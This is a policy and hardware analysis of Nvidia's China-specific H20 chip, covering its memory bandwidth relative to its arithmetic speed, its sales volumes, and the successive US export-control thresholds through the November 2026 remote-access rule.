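Nvidia's H20 has about eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed as the H100 or the world's AI chips on average. Nvidia designed it for China, where customers bought about 1.5 million. These chips add very little to total arithmetic speed but a lot to total memory bandwidth.

### A Hopper chip with most of its arithmetic removed

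In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on the arithmetic performance of chips sold to China. This ended sales there of the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. That November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of a replacement called the H20, that mass production was about a month away, and that the chip's performance was right at the new limits.

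The H20 is a Hopper chip, like the H100, but it is much slower at arithmetic and has slightly more memory. The H20's specifications are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the H100's are from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. The prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for 2024.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |
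| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.2 |
| Fastest links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1 |
| Bandwidth per H100e | 3.35 TB/s | 26.7 TB/s | 8 |
| Price | $28,200 | $12,200 | 0.43 |

Removing 41% of the H100's cores would leave 59% of its speed. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's speed, so each of its remaining cores must be doing about a quarter of the work of an H100 core.

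At its price, the H20 is a bad buy for training but a good one for decode. Enough H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100 cost $82,000, nearly three times the price of the H100. But a terabyte per second of memory bandwidth costs about $3,000 on an H20 and $8,400 on an H100.

### The training run and the 70-billion-parameter model again

In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation finished a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The same number of H20s would take 195 days, and finishing in 29 days would take about 670,000 of them. If all 1.5 million H20s were in one cluster, they could finish the run in 13 days, but several companies own them and keep them at many sites.

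The H20 does have one advantage in training. It should spend less time than the H100 waiting for data from other chips, because its links are as fast but its arithmetic is much slower. It needs only about 160 operations per byte sent to stay fully used, compared with 1,100 for the H100. But an H20 cluster needs almost seven times as many chips to match the speed of an H100 cluster, and all of them have to be connected, housed and maintained.

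When the same 70-billion-parameter model runs inference for a single user with 8-bit weights, an H20 reads the 70 GB of weights in 17.5 milliseconds and produces 57 tokens per second, while an H100 produces 48.

The H20 loses its lead over the H100 as users are added. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on the H20 at a batch of 37, compared with 295 on the H100. Patel and Singh point out that Nvidia's move from the A100 to the H100 raised this threshold and so left more of decode limited by bandwidth. The H20 lowers the threshold. Its output stops growing at about 2,100 tokens per second, and if the KV cache is ignored, the H100 overtakes it at 45 users. With 295 users, the H100 produces nearly seven times as much.

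But the KV cache often keeps batches smaller than this. The table gives the roofline limit in several situations, with each system holding as many conversations as fit in its memory. The calculation excludes time lost to communication between chips and any arithmetic not done with the weights.

| Situation | H100, tokens/s per chip | H20, tokens/s per chip | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user | 48 | 57 | 1.2 |
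| One chip, conversations of 4,000 tokens | 300 | 830 | 2.8 |
| Eight chips, conversations of 4,000 tokens | 2,200 | 2,100 | 0.9 |
| Eight chips, conversations of 128,000 tokens | 69 | 85 | 1.2 |
| Eight chips, 4,000 tokens, cache 90% smaller | 14,100 | 2,100 | 0.15 |
| Reading new input (prefill) | 14,100 | 2,100 | 0.15 |

The H20 does best in the second row because the weights take 70 GB on either chip. That leaves 26 GB free on the H20, enough for 20 conversations, and 10 GB on the H100, enough for seven. In an eight-chip server, the weights take a much smaller share of the memory, and the H20 serves enough users at once that its arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

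Long inputs can also cancel the H20's advantage, because its prefill is slower. An H20 takes 0.4 milliseconds longer than an H100 to process each input token and, with one user, 3.4 milliseconds less to generate each output token. The H20 is therefore slower overall if the new input is more than about eight times as long as the output. With more users, the H20 saves less time per output token, so this break-even ratio falls.

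In AgentX, the benchmark of recorded coding sessions, the median request has about 320 input tokens for every output token. An H20 handles such work well only if the operator caches nearly all of the earlier conversation. An operator who also owns a few faster chips could use those for prefill and the H20s for decode.

### Models with smaller caches

Whether memory or arithmetic limits inference also depends on the model's design. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post on the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala describes multi-head latent attention, a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shrinks the KV cache by more than 90%. Somala writes that this moves short and medium-length conversations towards being limited by arithmetic, while very long ones are still limited by memory.

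This seems right for an H100 but is doubtful for an H20. When running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a chip performs about 8 operations on each byte of cache it reads. If the cache shrinks to a tenth of its size and the arithmetic stays the same, the chip performs about 80 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 591 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so memory is still the limit. An H20 can perform only 74, so arithmetic becomes the limit even for a very long conversation.

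However, DeepSeek's models also use only a small part of their weights for each token. This lowers the arithmetic per user, so the H100 needs a larger batch to overtake the H20. Specifications alone don't show which of these two opposing effects is stronger.

### The evidence for "20% faster"

People who argue about the H20 often say it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Patel, Nishball and Xie put the advantage at over 20% in a 2023 article, before the chip went into mass production. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that campaigned against H20 sales, cites that article for the figure. Somala gives a 20% higher peak token rate and a 25% shorter delay between tokens "at low batch sizes", but doesn't say which sizes.

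The 20% figure almost exactly matches the difference between the two chips' bandwidths, so it is plausible for small batches, but it shouldn't be generalized to all inference. The 25% figure is harder to explain, because the extra bandwidth would shorten the delay by only 16%.

One possible reason is that small tasks can leave much of a big chip idle. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares the H100 with the L40S, a smaller Nvidia chip with less than half the bandwidth. The L40S did better in decode with 32 sequences, a small model and 32-bit arithmetic, because much of the H100 sat idle. The H20 also has fewer cores than the H100, so it may do better at small batches than expected from its bandwidth.

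### Fifteen months of sales

Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024 and stopped in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the chip brought in about 13% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue in that time, and $4.6 billion in spring 2025. Dividing by its estimated prices gives the number of chips:

| Period | H20 revenue | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million |
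| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 0.4 million |

The first row fits an analyst estimate, reported by Reuters, of about a million chips and over $12 billion in 2024. With Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, the number could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives a total of 1.5 million, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so it isn't a separate check.

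The research firm IDC's estimate is much higher, at 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. H20s and smuggled chips together total far fewer, so IDC is probably including many less powerful cards.

Sales would have been much larger if the US government had not intervened. The Institute for Progress reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in early 2025, or about 1.3 million chips. In April the government began requiring a licence for the chip, which froze the orders.

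In July the US government told Nvidia that it could resume sales to China. It then announced a 15% fee on them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them, and that sales did not resume. The Institute for Progress says that the United States has approved the chip for export only in limited quantities. Nvidia's November 2026 forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

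### One million H20s in each denominator

The next table shows what a million H20s contribute to the world totals for the end of 2025. The last row uses a guess, based on bandwidth, that an H20 does 1.2 times as much agentic work as an H100.

| Count | One million H20s | World | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 150,000 H100e | 21 million | 0.7% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 million TB/s | 70 million | 5.7% |
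| Agentic work | 48,000 GB300-equivalents | 3.6 to 6.7 million | 0.7% to 1.3% |

The H20's share of the world's bandwidth is eight times its share of the world's arithmetic speed, whereas Blackwell chips have nearly the same share of both. If all 1.5 million H20s had a location-verification mechanism and no other chips did, the mechanism would cover 1% of the world's arithmetic speed and nearly 9% of its bandwidth.

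The share in the last row is so low because the index favours large racks, while H20s are usually installed in servers of eight. For a modestly sized model, their share would be much closer to the 5.7%.

A count of AI compute can also exclude the H20 entirely. In January 2025 the United States drew up caps on the AI chips that many countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that H20s did not count towards these caps.

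### Is the H20 a frontier chip?

The Institute for Progress and Somala both argue that a country that can run more inference can also make better models, because developers now use inference to improve models as well as to serve customers, for instance by generating training data. In their view, the H20 was the best inference chip China could lawfully buy, and American rules allowed its sale because they measured the wrong thing. Somala adds that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters are scattered groups of chips, which would be a serious handicap in pretraining but matters much less for inference. Old chips also stay useful for inference longer than for training, so each year's sales have effects long afterwards.

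Nvidia could sell more chips than it can make, and the Institute for Progress argues that each H20 therefore uses manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer.

The think tank also disputes that the H20 is useless for training. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Tencent's published code mentions H20s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H20s could train such a model in 68 days. This evidence is fairly weak, because the instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would also be nearly 30 times larger than Hunyuan-Large's.

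The first argument for selling the H20 to China is that its arithmetic is slow. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to replace one H100, which is a real disadvantage in pretraining. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary when Nvidia designed the chip, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while keeping the best ones for the United States and its allies.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a different argument to President Trump, warning that the United States needs continued chip exports to keep its lead in AI (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's software to Huawei's, which many complain is unstable and poorly documented. If export restrictions keep them from buying Nvidia chips, they have to use Huawei's software, which gives Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to improve it.

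The hardware comparison also supports this side, because withholding the H20 achieves little if Chinese buyers can get a comparable chip at home. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's 16-bit speed, 80% of its memory bandwidth and a third more memory. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Chinese chips are starting to compete seriously in inference, though not in training.

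A ban can also push buyers towards stronger chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. Many of these chips were Blackwells, so Epoch AI converts the total to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would have bought 88,000 H20s, or only 13,000 H100-equivalents.

The case for sales is weakest on quantity. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia sold around a million H20s. A Chinese company that wanted hundreds of thousands of inference chips that year could not simply have bought them from Huawei. The smuggled chips didn't fill the gap either, since they were worth $1 billion, compared with $16 billion of frozen orders.

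The supporters of sales have a stronger case about what happened next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, measured by rated arithmetic speed, and attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports. But Huawei was expanding anyway, and the Chinese government was blocking the H20 for much of that time, so it is hard to say how much of this shift American policy caused.

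Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure H20s by their training capacity or their inference capacity. For pretraining a model on the largest scale, 1.5 million H20s are worth about 224,000 H100s, which is useful to China but not decisive. That number is badly misleading as a guide to how many AI agents China can run, because the H20 is much better suited to inference than to training.

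### The H20's share of China's compute

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The H20s make up 8% of this total and 12% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China.

The H20s' share of memory bandwidth is far larger, about 45% of the total for AI chips in China by the following estimates. The H20s can move 6 million terabytes per second. ChinaTalk's chip counts and the published specifications give roughly 3 million for Huawei's chips and 1 million for the older Nvidia chips that China bought legally. Smuggled chips add about 1.5 million if they have the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed. Other Chinese makers' chips add perhaps 1.9 million, on the guess that they match the Ascend 910B. If smuggling were at the top of ChinaTalk's range, about three times its central estimate, the H20s' share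 would still be over a third.

These shares are from early 2026 and have probably fallen since, because Huawei has continued to produce chips while H20 sales have not resumed. The United States approved sales of the stronger H200 to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, according to Forkast, although Chinese regulators initially delayed them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent have now received some H200s, but that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. An H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of an H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. If many more H200s arrive, H20s will soon make up a negligible share of China's training capacity but still a substantial share of its memory bandwidth.

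## US export rules and what their thresholds count

A law that requires a hardware governance mechanism has to define which chips must carry it, and the easiest way is to use an existing category. In the United States this is usually 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the Commerce Department's list of controlled exports. Chips fall under 3A090 based on their arithmetic speed, so a mechanism tied to it covers the chips that contribute most to total training capacity, even if lawmakers were worried about inference.

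### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips classified under entry 3A090, computers under the matching entry 4A090, and products under a few related entries.

Later versions are looser. Representative Huizenga's June 2026 text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year. Instead of location checks, the department could also accept on-site audits or a trusted American company's statement that it still has all its chips. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or location verification that needs new hardware. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who expects a periodic audit can move incriminating equipment before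 the auditors arrive, and that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after the Act passes.

The Act is not yet law, but it probably will be soon. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

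The Act's June text exempts chips inside the United States, where Epoch AI places 72% of the compute sold since 2022. Even if every chip elsewhere had the mechanism, it would cover only 28% of the world's compute, measured by arithmetic speed. That share includes Chinese-made chips, which American law doesn't reach.

The Act also leaves out chips that fall below 3A090. If it had been in force when Nvidia began selling the H20, it would not have covered any of the 1.5 million sold, which account for nearly 9% of the world's memory bandwidth. The Commerce Department might add such chips under the June text, which extends to "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". But the text has no test of equivalence, so it is unclear whether it covers a chip that matches an H100 in memory but not in arithmetic.

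Faisal reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI chips) to install software that can track processors for government audits. Coverage under this requirement depends on who the customer is rather than on an export category.

### October 2022: arithmetic speed and links

The Commerce Department's first rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created 3A090. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

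- bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800
- data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 GB per second

Multiplying by the bit length gives a chip roughly the same score at each precision. The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, and its score is about 15,830 either way.

The thresholds closely match the A100, Nvidia's best chip at its release in 2020. The A100 scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 GB per second. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rule as a ban on chips at least as capable as the A100.

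The rule did not count memory bandwidth. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the 600 GB figure as a total over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, but the rule excluded transfers to "volatile memories", which lose their contents without power and include HBM. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out a companion entry for weaker chips, which has the same exclusion and starts at 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB per second of transfers.

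The rule was a fairly good test of training capacity because it set conditions on both arithmetic and links. Its weakness was that it covered only chips that met both. The H800 had the H100's full arithmetic speed but was not covered, because its links ran at only 400 GB per second.

The H200 is a useful test case for each rule because it differs from the H100 only in its memory. Both chips score 15,832 and have links of 900 GB per second, so both would have needed a licence under the 2022 rule for the same reasons.

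### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links, which put an end to the H800. It named the arithmetic score total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure:

- TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation
- performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced processor dies in square millimetres

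The peak is the rate for dense arithmetic. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest product counts. The thresholds, part of which Export Compliance Daily lists, are:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Performance density stops a chipmaker from escaping the rule by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. If Nvidia cut an H100 into seven equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,262, well below 4,800. But the H100's processor die measures 814 square millimetres, so each piece would measure 116 and have the same density as the whole chip, 19.4, which would still put it in 3A090.a.

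The H20 falls below the export thresholds because it is a full-sized die with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and its performance density is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4, the same as the H100. Its TPP is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. The Institute for Progress puts the H200 at almost ten times the limits and McGuire puts it at nine times, but both seem to be comparing its TPP with 1,600, the lowest TPP at which any chip can need a licence.

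The bureau said it wanted to control chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". A rule that measures only arithmetic fits that purpose, but it set no limit on the memory of chips used for inference.

TPP is also a flawed measure of training capacity. The Institute for Progress points out in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that TPP treats operations at different bit lengths as comparable, when for many tasks they aren't. A B300, a Blackwell chip sold in servers of eight, does 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 13,500 trillion in 4-bit. These speeds give TPPs of 36,000 and 54,000, and the higher figure is the official score. But industry experts told the institute in late 2025 that nobody was using the extra 4-bit speed to train models. The B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP and 2.3 by the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses.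 A coverage share calculated in TPP would therefore give the newest chips about 50% more weight than one calculated in 8-bit speed.

### December 2024 and April 2025: two limits on memory

In December 2024 the United States began to control HBM itself. The rule added memory stacks to the list as 3A090.c, with a measure much like performance density:

memory bandwidth density = a stack's bandwidth in GB per second ÷ its area in square millimetres

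The export limit on memory bandwidth density is 2 GB per second per square millimetre, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The H200 gets its 4.8 TB per second of memory bandwidth from six stacks, or 800 GB per second each. Each stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is nearly 7 GB per second per square millimetre.

However, the rule doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. It keeps HBM from Chinese companies that want to build their own AI chips, especially Huawei, but it had no effect on Nvidia's sales of finished chips. The H20 stayed legal with all its memory. McGuire notes the odd result that an H200 contains memory that nobody may ship to China separately.

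The government imposed the limit on finished chips in April 2025 by sending chipmakers letters that said certain products now needed a licence. It never published the limit as a rule. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Press reports put the memory bandwidth limit at 1.4 terabytes per second. The reported bandwidth of Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, is just under that, at 1.398 terabytes per second, which supports the figure.

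The H200's memory bandwidth is 3.4 times that limit. The H100 is also far over it, but this was the first rule that could distinguish the two chips by how far they exceed a limit. McGuire describes the controls since then as banning chips that exceed either a total processing performance (TPP) limit or a memory bandwidth limit.

A seller can get around a limit on each chip's bandwidth by dividing the bandwidth among more chips. Performance density fixed the same weakness in limits on arithmetic. Three RTX 6000Ds together can read memory slightly faster than one H20, but they can't work together as well on one large model because they lack fast links. It therefore makes sense that the letters include link bandwidth.

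### January 2026: case-by-case review up to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. JD Supra describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips in 3A090 still need a licence. But officials had presumed that they would refuse, and they now consider each application on its merits if the chip meets both conditions:

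- TPP < 21,000
- total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 GB per second

Total DRAM bandwidth is the chip's combined bandwidth to its dynamic random-access memory, the type of memory that includes HBM. It leaves out memory on the processor itself, which some inference chips rely on.

The H200 reaches 75% of the TPP limit and 74% of the bandwidth limit. It has this margin because the limits are just above the specifications AMD gives for the MI325X, a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second. Blackwell's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second.

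The B30A is a reduced Blackwell chip for China that Trump had declined to approve. The Institute for Progress puts it at about half a B300. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB per second, less than the H200's and well within the limit. But half of the B300's official TPP would give it about 27,000, which is too high. If the rule counted only 8-bit arithmetic, the figure would be about 18,000 and the chip would qualify. Its 4-bit arithmetic, which developers were hardly using for training, therefore disqualifies it.

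Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) lists further restrictions. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. The softer policy applies only to exports from the United States, and officials still apply a presumption of denial to shipments of the same chips to China from a third country.

### The argument over selling the H200

The administration's stated reason was that the United States should lead in AI worldwide. Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau of Industry and Security's under secretary, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". McGuire writes that officials also worried that Huawei would become a serious competitor.

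The Institute for Progress and McGuire both argue that H200 sales would not hold Huawei back. They expect imported H200s to add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's chips, because Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. The institute adds that Beijing can reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever the United States sells.

The institute also estimated what it would cost a Chinese lab to match an American one. It took B300 clusters as the American standard and assumed that servers make up 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%. It takes 2.25 H200 servers to match the 8-bit speed of one B300 server. At the institute's prices the calculation goes like this, with a final column that applies the same method to memory bandwidth:

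| | B300 cluster | H200s with equal arithmetic speed | H200s with equal memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers per B300 server | 1 | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| Servers, cost | 71 | 87 | 65 |
| Networking, cost | 19 | 43 | 32 |
| Energy, cost | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Total cost | 100 | 145 | 108 |

The total of 145 agrees with the institute's own figure of around 50% extra for training with H200s. Most of the extra cost is for networking, since more servers need more connections. Matching the cluster's memory bandwidth with H200s costs only 8% extra.

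Nvidia, however, advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The institute thinks this is a best case and divides it by three corrections:

- 2, because Nvidia ran the model in 4-bit form only on Blackwell
- 3.5, because slow links between groups of eight H200s held them back
- 2.5, because Blackwell chips cost more

This leaves a 1.7-fold advantage per dollar. The correction for links is doubtful because it assumes that a buyer could connect far more than eight H200s at full speed. Nvidia once advertised links that could do this but apparently no longer sells them. Experts told the institute that without such links, the H200's disadvantage on typical large models would be 2.5-fold to 5-fold.

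Later evidence suggests that even this comparison overrates the H200 for AI agents. Nvidia's best AgentX result, an 80-fold advantage, doesn't account for price, but no plausible price difference would reduce it to 5-fold. The institute's estimate of near parity probably holds for smaller models and for users who don't mind waiting.

The institute estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 exports, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on how many H200s China bought and how much American labs used 4-bit arithmetic. These ratios are based on arithmetic speed, so they reflect training capacity better than inference capacity.

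McGuire considered exports of three million H200s to China in 2026, about 9% of the computing power that Nvidia was expected to produce. China would acquire more computing power that year than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. If four companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest operating at the time. Each company's 750,000 H200s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days at 40% utilisation.

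Adding three million H200s to the chips already in China would increase training capacity proportionally more than inference capacity. On the earlier estimates of that stock, they would multiply its arithmetic speed by 2.7 but its memory bandwidth by only 2.1, because the H20s already provide so much bandwidth.

Nothing on this scale has happened, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. The fears about three million chips therefore look overstated so far, but the sales have also done little to keep Chinese developers on American technology. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still maintains that older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Congress is moving towards tighter restrictions. Faisal writes that the AI Overwatch Act, which is also headed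 for the defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

### November 2026: remote access

Export rules apply to a chip's destination, and until recently a Chinese company could rent chips in another country without breaking the rules. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

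Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on remote access to chips. Exporters need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant when these customers together have access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also applies if the data centre's owner takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

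The threshold has no memory measure, so the memory bandwidth that a customer can rent below it depends on the chip:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP | Their memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,700 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3,600 TB/s |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 4,900 TB/s |

A customer who rents H200s gets 43% more bandwidth than one who rents H100s, and A100s provide nearly twice as much. The rule covers only chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090, so its licence requirement doesn't apply to H20s, which fall outside 3A090, or to HBM sold separately.

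The limit of 12,000,000 TPP, enough for 757 H100s, is strict for training but much more generous for inference. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could serve about 40,000 simultaneous conversations with the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, at roughly 40 tokens per second each.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

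Such a separation would hinder training far more than inference, because sites that share a training run are linked almost by definition, which servers answering different users don't need to be. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of many unconnected providers, put a copy of its model on each set, and serve a large number of customers without any site crossing the threshold. Officials might decide that the company's software for routing users between sites counts as a link. If they don't, the rule will push large training runs out of rented foreign data centres but still allow a good deal of inference there.

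Staying below the threshold is impractical at large scale, because replacing the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold. The rule also makes suitable sites harder to find by adding licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

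McGuire expected Chinese companies to use imported H200s mainly for training, and to gather them at a few large sites because training is easiest with all the chips in one place. That would have moved training to China and left inference spread across Chinese and foreign data centres. With hardly any H200s arriving, the training that leaves rented data centres will have to run on other chips already in China, on Huawei's chips, or at foreign sites that obtain a licence. The details could still change, since the Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

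### Which chips each rule catches

The table applies each rule's measures to eight Nvidia chips. "Arithmetic" means a chip exceeds the limit on arithmetic speed. For October 2022, it also means the chip's links were fast enough for it to need a licence. For April 2025, the table uses the reported memory limit of 1.4 terabytes per second. For January 2026, "neither" means a chip is within both limits and so qualifies for case-by-case review. For November 2026, "arithmetic" means a chip belongs to 3A090 and counts towards the 12,000,000 TPP. The B30A's figures are half the B300's. The table omits the December 2024 rule because that rule applies to separate memory stacks, not to finished chips.

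| Chip | TPP | Memory, TB/s | Oct 2022 | Oct 2023 | Apr 2025 | Jan 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | Memory | Neither | Arithmetic |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Neither | Arithmetic | Memory | Neither | Arithmetic |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | Memory | Neither | Arithmetic |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | Memory | Neither | Arithmetic |
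| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Neither | Neither | Memory | Neither | Neither |
| RTX 6000D | under 2,400 | 1.4 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| B30A | 27,000 | 4.0 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | Memory | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | Memory | Both | Arithmetic |

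## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's stock of compute

Congress can require a mechanism in Nvidia's chips but not in Huawei's, so the compute that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers supply limits how much of the world's compute an American mechanism could cover. Nearly all of these companies' chips are in China. Huawei had planned to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad, but *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has dropped the plan because it can't make enough for Chinese buyers.

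### The 910C and the two versions of the 950

Huawei's best chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The 950 followed in 2026 in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode, which have the same processor but different memory. The figures for the 950 are from Epoch AI, and most of those for the older chips are from Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory (H100 = 1) | TB/s per H100e |
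|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 0.34 | 1.6 TB/s | 0.48 | 64 GB | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.96 | 128 GB | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s | 0.48 | 128 GB | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 | 144 GB | 1.8 | 7.9 |

The 910C's ratio of 0.76 is based on 16-bit speeds because the chip has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Those speeds are theoretical, and in DeepSeek's tests the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance.

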